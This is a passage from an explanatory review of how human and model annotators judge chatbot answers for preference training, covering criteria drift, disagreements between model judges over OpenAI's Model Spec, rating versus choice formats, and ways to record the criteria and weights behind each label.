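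A developer may not be able to write complete guidelines in advance. In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) watched 15 data scientists and engineers develop criteria for model judges. As the participants saw more results, they made their criteria more specific or more general, and sometimes changed their own judgements. Other researchers call this "criteria drift". In a labelling project, it would mix labels made under early and late versions of a criterion in one dataset, even if the written guideline never changed.

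### Three judges and one specification

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether a long written standard settles most disputes. They used OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. They had language models write hundreds of thousands of requests that each force a choice between two values, such as doing exactly what the user asks and giving sound business advice. Five OpenAI models then answered the requests.

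Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the answers. o3 was also one of the five models that wrote them. Each judge received the complete specification, the request and one answer, and had to label the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Of 5,000 answers, Claude labelled 48.1% non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, close to the roughly 0.45 for InstructGPT's human annotators, although the tasks were very different.

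Claude was the strictest judge overall, but strictness explains only part of the conflict. Claude and o3 disagreed on 32.5% of the answers, but they would have disagreed on only 12.6% if Claude had flagged everything o3 flagged plus some others. The figures imply that Claude alone flagged about 23% of the answers, and that o3 alone, though more lenient, flagged about 10%, or roughly 500 answers.

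One disputed answer shows where the conflict came from. A parent asks for a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change, which conflict with the family's beliefs, but still prepares the children for college. The model supplies a detailed curriculum without either topic. o3 rated the answer as compliant with the specification because the request was permissible and nothing in the curriculum was false. Claude rated it as a violation because the specification calls for factual accuracy and the answer deliberately omitted two well-established theories.

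Both judges read the answer correctly, but they disagreed about whether an accurate text can fail a rule on accuracy because of what it leaves out, and the rule does not settle that. As with the psychiatrists' dispute over disclaimers, the rule can't be made clearer until someone makes a decision, in this case between the parent's wishes and the children's education.

The case also suggests a risk in replacing annotators with one model. If Claude labelled all the data, curricula like this one would consistently lose to ones that included evolution, but if o3 labelled it, they might not. Either dataset could pass a test that repeats questions to check for consistency, and the developer would have adopted a policy without deciding on it. Disagreement among several different judges would at least reveal such cases, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues recommend using it for this purpose.

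A kappa of 0.42 probably understates agreement on ordinary requests. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, and the high share of flagged answers suggests these 5,000 came from the requests on which the OpenAI models had differed most. On a random sample of the requests, a majority of judges passed all five models' answers 76% of the time.

Compliance is also easier to judge than preference in one respect, because two very different answers can both comply. When a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defence, all five models refused. Some also suggested other ways to stay safe, while others only refused. The judges found all five responses compliant. An annotator choosing between two of these refusals would need a further criterion, and the choice would depend on the annotator's own view of what a good refusal contains.

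Written guidelines can still help model judges. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026), guidelines written for human annotators substantially improved the models' performance on every dataset, compared with a minimal task description. But the results may depend on the exact wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several phrasings of one instruction that were meant to have the same meaning. Using synonyms changed the model's annotations by about 3 percentage points, which could be chance, while turning verbs into nouns changed them by 16.5 points. A developer who uses a model judge should therefore try several phrasings before treating its verdicts as an application of the guideline.

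### Assigning instructions at random

A stronger test of instructions would give randomly chosen groups different versions and keep everything else the same. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) did this with paths through a simple video game instead of chatbot answers. Participants learned to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid. They lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching the goal. They then compared pairs of short paths.

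Everyone learned the same scoring rules, but they could reasonably judge a path either by the points collected so far or by how good the driver's decisions were, given where they lead. A path that picks up a nearby coin can have more points so far than one that heads straight for the goal, even though heading for the goal is the better decision. Two people who wanted the same outcome could therefore give opposite labels.

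In one experiment, three groups of nine people differed only in the question they saw, which was "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes shifted people towards choosing by the points collected, with a small but statistically significant effect. The question about decision-making had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. In a version of the game with random teleportation, neither of two new comparisons produced a significant shift in the intended direction, and one question significantly shifted people towards a criterion it was not meant to encourage.

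Training had a clearer effect. The researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities, let them practise with feedback, and changed the question to match. Both groups then followed the criterion they had learned much more closely than an untrained group. In a new game, the training still worked for counting points but not for judging decisions. The researchers suspect the harder calculation tired people out.

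In a separate experiment with about 40 people in each group, showing either quantity on the screen changed participants' choices, even though nobody had told them to use it. The layout of a labelling tool can evidently influence labels in ways the written guidelines don't specify.

Following an instruction more closely did not always produce better training data. When participants labelled the game they had trained on, labels from the group taught to count points led to worse learned rewards than labels from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the scoring rules from judgements based on points. A developer who measured only how well annotators followed the guideline would have judged the training successful.

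These experiments show that instructions can change labels while people's goals stay the same, which comparisons between projects such as InstructGPT and HH-RLHF cannot show. The size of the effect may not carry over to chatbot answers, because players could calculate the right choice under each criterion, while there is no formula for how much brevity is worth in an answer about sleep. Most groups had nine or ten people, so the experiments could also have missed moderate effects of the wording. The wording of the item being rated may also matter. In a survey reported in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of equivalent prompts, and the ratings shifted by an average of 17.7 points out of 100, although only one of the two shifts was statistically significant.

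### Ratings against choices

The form of the question can matter as much as its wording. Developers can ask annotators to score each answer separately, as in HelpSteer2, or to choose between two, as in InstructGPT. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgement on answers from Alpaca 7B, a small model. To compare them, they treated the higher-scored answer in each pair as the preferred one and equal scores as a tie. The two formats gave different results on 59% of 500 pairs.

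Most of these mismatches are mild. In 45% of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, which is to be expected when people score answers in whole numbers from 1 to 7. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14% of pairs. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two thirds of the time.

Agreement between the two formats was still poor. They matched on 41% of pairs, compared with the 33% expected by chance given how often each format produced each result, which is a kappa of only about 0.11. The 59% that didn't match should not be attributed to the format alone, because some of it is ordinary disagreement between people. When a fourth person judged a pair that three others had already judged, their verdict matched the majority 63% of the time, even with half credit when only one side called a tie.

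The annotators' explanations suggest that the format had some effect. On one pair, annotators who compared the answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Those who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and not following the instructions. Annotators noticed the contrast between the answers when they saw them side by side, and were more likely to compare an answer with the request when they saw it alone.

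The evaluation format also affected how training methods compared. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. When people chose between these answers and those of an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained reward model raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one. That 0.7-point difference is too small to show that ratings favour a model trained on ratings. But a developer who evaluated only by choices would have seen a clear advantage for the choice-trained model that did not appear under ratings.

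More recent evidence suggests that choices reduce one source of conflict, at least for pictures. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings through both ratings and choices, with five experts for each type of painting. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.70 for rankings based on the experts' ratings and 0.80 for rankings based on their choices. The same experts judged the same paintings by the same criteria, so differences between groups cannot explain the gap. The experts made many more choices than ratings, but the researchers report that choices still produced higher agreement when the numbers were equal.

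Choices have an advantage partly because they are not affected by how strictly each expert uses the scale, as the three psychiatrists' ratings were. But only ratings show whether an expert considers both paintings excellent or both poor.

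## Recording the criteria behind each judgement

A rating or choice does not show which criterion the annotator applied. Developers can record the criterion in several ways, which differ in who supplies it and when.

| What the developer stores | Who supplies it | Possible entry for the sleep question |
|---|---|---|
| A criterion fixed before judging | The developer | Judged by brevity: B |
| A verdict on each criterion | The annotator | More complete: A. Shorter: B. |
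| Tags or a written reason | The annotator, usually after choosing | "Too long. I only wanted a tip for tonight." |
| A criterion inferred afterwards | A researcher or a model, from finished labels | Prefers answers with more steps |

### A criterion fixed before judging

In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) start from a distinction by the economist Amartya Sen, who calls a value judgement basic if it should hold in all conceivable circumstances and non-basic otherwise. They argue that many, perhaps most, preference labels are non-basic. For example, the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They therefore propose fixing a context first and then asking which answer is better in it. The context can be a criterion, a description of the user, or anything else the prompt leaves out.

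Their argument for this rests on an upper bound on a reward model's error. Write z for a context, p(z) for its true probability given the prompt, and Δ(z) for the true gap in value between two answers in that context. The overall gap Δ is the average of Δ(z) over the contexts. A hat marks the reward model's estimate of each quantity. Then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)| |p(z) − p̂(z)|.

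The first sum is the error in predicting preferences once the context is known. The second is the error in inferring the context, and it counts most where the model predicts a large gap between the answers.

Suppose that 60% of the people who send the sleep question want a full plan, which gives A an advantage of 2, and 40% want a quick tip, which gives B an advantage of 2. The true average gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4. A model that has both gaps right but puts the share who want a plan at 80% will estimate 1.2, an error of 0.8 due to the wrong estimate of context. A model that has the shares right but puts the plan-seekers' gap at 1.5 will estimate 0.1, an error of 0.3 due to the wrong estimate of preferences. A model that makes both mistakes has an error of 0.4 because they partly cancel, although the bound is 1.0.

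If a particular user wants a tip but the model infers that they want a plan, the inference term alone is |−2 − 2| = 4. Recording the context removes this term from the training data, but not from the finished chatbot's conversations with new users, because the chatbot must still ask or infer what each one wants.

The bound divides the problem into two parts that a developer can work on separately, inferring the context and predicting the preference given that context. It does not prove that recording contexts reduces error, since it holds for any reward model that averages over contexts. How hard each part is depends on how specific the context is. With no context, all the error is in prediction. A context such as "the preferred answer is B" makes prediction trivial, but inferring that context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues also measure error against the average value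 across users, which is only one possible target.

### Criteria, scenarios and user profiles

A recorded criterion helps only if reward models use it. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two answers and two contexts, where each context makes a different answer better. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, with one answer covering nutrition and history and the other the economics of the pizza industry. A reward model that ignores the context should be right half the time.

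Each context was written both as a one-sentence criterion, such as asking for verified nutritional facts, and as a scenario, such as a student writing for a nutrition class. In a small check, people agreed with the intended answer on 97% of the criteria and 95% of the scenarios. In a separate test, GPT-4 Turbo relabelled the answers as five invented users would, and the models received only a profile of each user. The table shows how often four models from 2023 and 2024 agreed with the labels.

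| Model | Criterion | Scenario | User profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model, 7B | 86.7% | 74.9% | 70.7% |
| The same model, trained on such contexts | 98.5% | 96.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 92.5% | 81.1% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 73.8% |

Specific contexts helped most, as expected from the bound. The comparison with profiles is less reliable because the labels there were GPT-4 Turbo's guesses about what an invented person would like. When GPT-4 Turbo scored the same answers separately, it matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time, so some of the drop is probably due to noise in the labels. The trained model's 98.5% also overstates its performance, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote both its training and test data. On pairs from another project, with system prompts as contexts, training raised agreement from 67.9% to 78.7%.

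Models sometimes ignored the context. Pitis and colleagues took real choices from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and added an instruction to prefer bad answers. A model that followed this instruction should have disagreed with most of the human choices. The ordinary Mistral model still agreed with 64.8% of them, the trained version with 51.8%, and Llama 3 70B Instruct with 35.2%. Developers who store criteria should therefore check that the reward model's preference changes when the criterion does.

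The same Chatbot Arena data suggest that inferring the context is the harder part. The trained model agreed with 77.2% of the human choices without any context, 78.1% with a context that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two answers, and 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the person had chosen. The last figure is partly circular, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can restate it. But contexts guessed without seeing the choice barely helped, which is a reason to ask annotators for the context when they make their choices.

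One context can also serve for many labels from the same person. GPT-4 Turbo wrote a profile of each invented user from that user's choices, and the trained model applied it to new pairs. Agreement averaged 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, and 76.2% with one based on 32, compared with 80.3% for the true profile. So 32 choices gave about 85% of the true profile's benefit. The test used only five profiles, and real annotators would probably need to make more choices because, unlike simulated users, they get tired and change their minds between questions.

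Fixing the criterion in advance hides which criteria annotators would choose themselves, a drawback that these experiments do not measure. If a developer tells every annotator to judge the sleep answers by brevity, all ten labels will favour B, and nobody will learn that six of the ten annotators care more about completeness.

### A verdict on each criterion

Annotators can instead compare the two answers on several criteria. *LIVS* (2025) presents a dataset of this kind for computer-generated pictures of public spaces. Residents and community organisations in Montréal named 634 concepts they associated with fair public spaces, then reduced these to the criteria of accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. According to *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), 18 participants made 42,235 comparisons, and removing quality checks and incomplete submissions left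 37,710 usable ones.

Participants compared each pair of images on up to three of the six criteria and could answer "neutral". A planner can therefore see that one square looks safer and another more inviting, which a single preference would have hidden. But each participant made about 2,300 comparisons on average, so one person's idea of an inviting square could influence a large part of the data.

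The project used 35,510 of the comparisons to fine-tune an image generator. Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, reports that residents at a later workshop preferred the new version in 700 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100. He argues that this neutrality points to contested values, which call for discussion instead of further optimisation. It could also mean that the two images looked similar or that residents could not judge safety from a picture. If values were contested, residents would choose opposite images from the same pair, which is easy to check with each resident's separate verdicts but impossible with only the totals.

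The criteria also did not determine how to combine the verdicts. *LIVS* leaves conflicts between criteria, such as comfort and safety, to future work, and suggests weighting the criteria or looking for images that no alternative beats on every criterion.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, do show how to train on both kinds of label. In one of their tasks, people choose between two mushrooms and also say which one has the better colour, the better size and so on. The reward for a mushroom is a weighted sum of rewards for its features. The training loss is

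(1 − β) × loss on the overall choices + β × loss on the feature choices,

where β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the feature choices count.

Peng and colleagues also use what people leave out. If someone explains a choice by colour and spiciness, the researchers assume that no other feature mattered. They then swap the values of one or more of the other features between the two mushrooms and keep the label. Three unmentioned features can be swapped in seven combinations, so one human judgement produces seven extra training pairs.

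The method reached accurate rewards with fewer comparisons than training on overall choices alone, both for mushrooms and for booking flights. But annotators may still care about criteria they don't mention. In the sleep example, an annotator may choose A and mention only completeness, although she also likes short answers but finds length less important. The method would swap the lengths, keep A as the winner, and so teach the reward model that she does not care about length. If she had also said which answer had the better length and how much that mattered, the developer would not have to guess whether she cared about it.

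### Tags, written reasons and weights

Tags give annotators a quick way to state a reason. In *Multi-Agent Synergy-Driven Iterative Visual Narrative Synthesis*, Xi, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected comparisons of slide presentations on content, coherence and design, with each preference accompanied by tags, such as "text overflow" or "irrelevant image", and a short explanation. They trained a scoring model to predict the preferences and, as a second task, to match the reasons. A "text overflow" tag, for instance, directs the model towards features such as text density.

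This gives the model more to learn from than the choice alone, and Xi and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with human judgements. It also makes the model depend on the accuracy of the reasons. If annotators tag a bad layout when they disliked the topic, the second task will teach the model to attribute their dislike to the layout.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is a public example for chatbots. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. They ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking, scored criteria OpenAI supplied, and could add their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) later turned these criteria into a dataset covering 986 prompts in *CoVal*.

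CoVal participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. The sign shows whether an answer should meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size shows how much the participant cares. *LIVS* lacks these weights, but it records participants' verdicts on whether each answer met each criterion, which CoVal does not.

The ratings contain conflicts that a ranking would have hidden. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user requests it, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. Both have positive average ratings. Hitzig and colleagues keep both in the full dataset, but neither appears in the shorter version they also publish, which has up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. They warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among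 participants.

To score an answer with the full version, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it meets, weighting each in proportion to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 counts as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If half the participants rate a criterion 8 and the other half −8, it gets zero weight, as it would if nobody cared about it. They do not claim this is the best formula, and they published the raw ratings partly so that others could try alternatives.

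In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. The answer with the higher score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores agreed with the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs, whether they came from the full version with fifteen weighted criteria or the short version with four equally weighted ones. The additional criteria may still help predict individuals' preferences, which an average score for the crowd cannot predict well.

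Free text records more than tags, but it needs interpretation. OpenAI compared a researcher who read participants' explanations with a reasoning model that looked for patterns in the rankings and explanations. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. OpenAI did not check its final conclusions with the participants, and acknowledges that those conclusions may not match what participants meant.

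### Criteria inferred from finished labels

Most existing datasets record labels without the reasons for them, so researchers have tried to reconstruct those reasons. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) looks for a short list of written principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original labels as possible. A model first proposes principles based on the labelled pairs. The method then groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well they reproduce the labels, and discards those that do badly.

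When all annotators' labels are pooled, this search tends to find the majority's criterion. On the sleep question, the principle "choose the more complete answer" reproduces 60% of the labels and "choose the shorter answer" only 40%. If the whole dataset is split the same way, the best list of principles will omit brevity, although 40% of annotators always judged by it. Searching each annotator's labels separately would avoid this, but only if the developer had recorded who made each label.

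Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for differences between answers without specifying them in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the results. This network describes each pair by a few features from a larger set, here about 4 out of 32. A language model then put each feature into words, and a regression estimated its effect on people's choices, with answer length held constant.

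Across seven datasets, predictions based on the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as a reward model did. The features also revealed conflicts between datasets. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), while engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points in HH-RLHF. A developer who combined the two datasets would train on contradictory criteria even if every annotator had been consistent.

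But the method is poorly suited to questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. Movva and colleagues removed these questions because the numerical representations they use are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. The features also correlate with people's choices but may not have caused them. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, by Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, presents a method that starts from a trained reward model instead of the annotators' choices and turns it into readable criteria. If the reward model learned from pooled labels, these criteria describe a mixture of the annotators' standards, not any one person's.

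Even simple measurements of the answers can improve predictions of the pooled choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray* gave reward models four extra facts about each answer in HH-RLHF: its length, its toxicity, whether it refused, and how closely it matched the prompt. Without them, no model's ROC-AUC exceeded 0.74, and with them the best reached 0.84. However, this improvement does not show whether a particular annotator chose an answer because it was short.

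### Model judges that compare one criterion at a time

Criteria can also help a judge model predict people's choices. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,785 pairs of computer programs, mostly with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge. For each pair, the judge saw the task and both programs, then wrote its own criteria. On each criterion, it could choose program A, program B, a tie or insufficient evidence. The table shows how often different methods matched the human verdict, which could also be a tie.

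| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Scoring each program separately on each criterion (best of five methods) | 55.0% |
| One overall judgement | 60.4% |
| Comparing the programs on each criterion | 61.8% |
| The same, with finer criteria where there was a tie | 62.2% |
| One overall judgement, with guidance drawn from human choices | 64.4% |
| Full CriterAlign method | 66.3% |

Scoring each program separately against a list of criteria did worse than a single overall judgement, so listing criteria does not help by itself. The programs have to be compared directly. When both meet a criterion, their separate scores may be the same, even though a person who saw them side by side would notice that one meets it much better.

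Comparing the programs on each criterion beat the overall judgement by only 1.4 points, which could partly be chance. Most of the gain came from guidance written by a language model, which studied 20% of the data, set aside for this purpose, and summarised where people's choices tended to differ from the judge's. This guidance raised the overall judgement's score by 4 points without criteria. The judge's own criteria had evidently missed things people cared about or given them the wrong weight.

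The full method also repeats every comparison with the programs in reverse order and discards a criterion if its verdict changes. A labelling project could do the same with people, and could also give them the method's option of calling the evidence insufficient. In the last step of the method, the judge reads the remaining verdicts and makes an overall choice without fixed weights. Li, Cvejić and colleagues prefer this because one serious error can outweigh several small advantages in style. But it again leaves no record of how much each criterion counts, which is the most disputed part of the judgement.

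### A full record for the sleep question

Suppose ten annotators compare the two sleep answers. Each annotator chooses the better answer overall, says which is more complete and which is shorter, and divides ten points between completeness and brevity according to how much each criterion matters in this comparison.

| Annotators | Overall choice | More complete | Shorter | Points for completeness | Points for brevity |
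|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A | A | B | 7 | 3 |
| 7–10 | B | A | B | 1 | 9 |

Ten people form 45 pairs. Only 21 of these pairs agree on the overall choice, but all 45 agree on completeness and on brevity. The ten people disagree only about how much weight to give each criterion, and none of them has misread an answer.

The record does not determine which answer the chatbot should give. A majority vote favours A by six to four, but averaging the points gives 4.6 for completeness and 5.4 for brevity, which favours B. If annotators 7–10 had given brevity 7 points instead of 9, A would win under both rules, although the ten preference labels would be the same. The weights therefore record how strongly annotators favour one criterion over the other, information missing from the labels.

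Importance ratings also let annotators exaggerate. Four annotators who actually value brevity at 7 can give B the higher average by claiming 9. Giving everyone ten points stops people from gaining influence by using large numbers, but it assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. A low-income student who needs to know about the Pell Grant would get no more points than a student who hardly cares.

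Recording the criteria behind each judgement elicits people's values but does not reconcile them, so somebody must still choose a rule for doing that. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) treated eliciting values and reconciling them as separate problems. They proposed a "moral graph" for combining values and tried it with 500 Americans.

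A developer can sometimes let the weight given to each feature vary between users instead of applying a single rule to everyone. Movva and colleagues estimated individual weights from a few of each annotator's choices in the Community Alignment dataset, which improved predictions of that annotator's other choices. They suggest personalising only selected features, so that a user can get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting only the political views they already hold. The developer must also decide which features to personalise, because the data do not determine this.

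A developer may want to overrule the annotators on some criteria. When Movva and colleagues relabelled LMArena examples in which people had voted for harmful answers over refusals, the trained model's safety score on a benchmark rose by 37% with no loss in general performance. They could target these examples because they had identified the criterion behind the votes. A developer with only the pooled labels would have had to either accept or distrust the whole dataset.

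The record also helps distinguish the sources of conflict. If annotator 3 gave brevity 9 points and agreed that B was shorter but still chose A, she probably made a mistake or had a reason that the form did not cover. If her points changed from 7 to 2 when she saw the pair again, her judgement is unstable. An underspecified prompt is harder to spot, because annotators 7–10 may prefer brevity in general, or only because they pictured somebody lying awake at midnight. The form would also need to ask whom they had imagined.

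A reward model can learn only a limited amount from such a record, for two reasons. First, all ten annotators call A more complete, but this does not show whether B lacks one minor tip or nearly everything useful, so annotators should also say how large the difference is. Second, the reasons they give may not apply to other prompts. For example, someone who wants a full plan for better sleep may want only one sentence about which necklace to buy.

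### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Psychologists have known since at least the 1970s that people often explain their choices badly. The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from Movva and colleagues, who compared their inferred features with annotators' written explanations for 5,000 pairs of answers. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the features on which the two answers differed. The match rate was 33.3% when the features were instead chosen at random from those on which the answers did not noticeably differ.

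The 60.4% is therefore partly a result of generous matching. If a third of the explanations would match by luck, roughly 40% match for reasons other than luck. Even a true match shows only that the annotator mentioned a real difference between the answers, and something else may have decided her choice. A failed match doesn't show that she was wrong about why she chose, because many explanations are short and 32 features cannot cover everything.

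An annotator needs less self-knowledge to give a full record than to explain her choice. She can tell which sleep answer is shorter by looking at the answers, without examining her motives. She needs to know what influenced her choice only when she assigns the weights, and a developer can test those by using them to predict her choices on other pairs. If she gives brevity 9 points but regularly chooses the longer of two equally complete answers, her points are wrong. The test would miss an annotator who consistently misreads a criterion, because her verdicts would still match her choices.

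The order of the questions matters too. OpenAI's participants ranked the answers before rating the criteria, so some may have used the ratings to justify their rankings. But asking about criteria first could change the overall choice, as a checklist may have done in the experiments on added context. A developer could give each order to half the annotators and see whether their overall choices differ.

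### Cost, overlapping criteria and missing ones

Asking about six criteria and an overall choice makes seven questions per pair. A project that costs $5,000 with one question per pair would then cost less than $35,000, because annotators have to read both answers only once. In a user study, Peng and colleagues found that questions about features did not significantly increase effort compared with overall choices. The study used mushrooms with a few visible features, though, and checking two long answers for accuracy takes far more work than comparing two colours.

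Asking about fewer criteria per pair is cheaper but loses information about how the criteria relate. If annotators judge three of six criteria, chosen at random, each criterion is judged on half of the pairs, but any two are judged together on only a fifth. With 10,000 pairs, only 2,000 can be used to study whether safety and comfort conflict. Another option is to collect full records for a small share of the pairs, ideally including those on which annotators already disagree, and ordinary labels for the rest.

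Overlapping criteria can distort the result even when every verdict is correct. Suppose the form for the sleep question lists completeness, detail and brevity, and a developer weights them equally. A wins by two to one because completeness and detail are nearly the same quality. *Inverse Constitutional AI* groups similar principles for this reason, and Li, Cvejić and colleagues filter out redundant criteria. But criteria that usually go together can still differ. A brightly lit, empty square may be safe but uncomfortable, and merging safety and comfort would hide the cases in which residents have to choose between them.

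Any fixed list will also leave out some reasons. OpenAI supplied six criteria per prompt, but the CoVal dataset averages 15.4, so participants seem to have written more than half of them. Some criteria repeat one another, such as four of the thirteen for a prompt about universal basic income, which are differently worded requests for evidence from places that have tried it. Others are new, such as a request to consider a basic income that prevents starvation without covering all of a person's bills. Participants did not see one another's additions, so only the participant who wrote an addition rated it, and nobody knows how many others would have agreed.

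Models can extend a list of criteria with less human effort. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) does this while a chatbot is being trained. A language model compares an answer from the current version with one from a reference model, writes criteria that capture the differences, and adds them to the list. This can catch faults that appear only during training, which a list written beforehand would miss. Liu, Xu and colleagues built a large collection of prompts with synthetic criteria in *OpenRubrics*, but still describe producing reliable criteria at scale as a key challenge. CriterAlign's gain from human guidance suggests that this is because criteria written by a model reflect the model's estimate of what people want.

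Recording the overall choice as well helps a developer notice missing criteria. If many annotators rate A at least as good as B on every listed criterion and still choose B, the list is probably missing a criterion. Their comments may show what to add. They may also reveal preferences that no list can capture. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view on how bouncy or colourful a ball should be.
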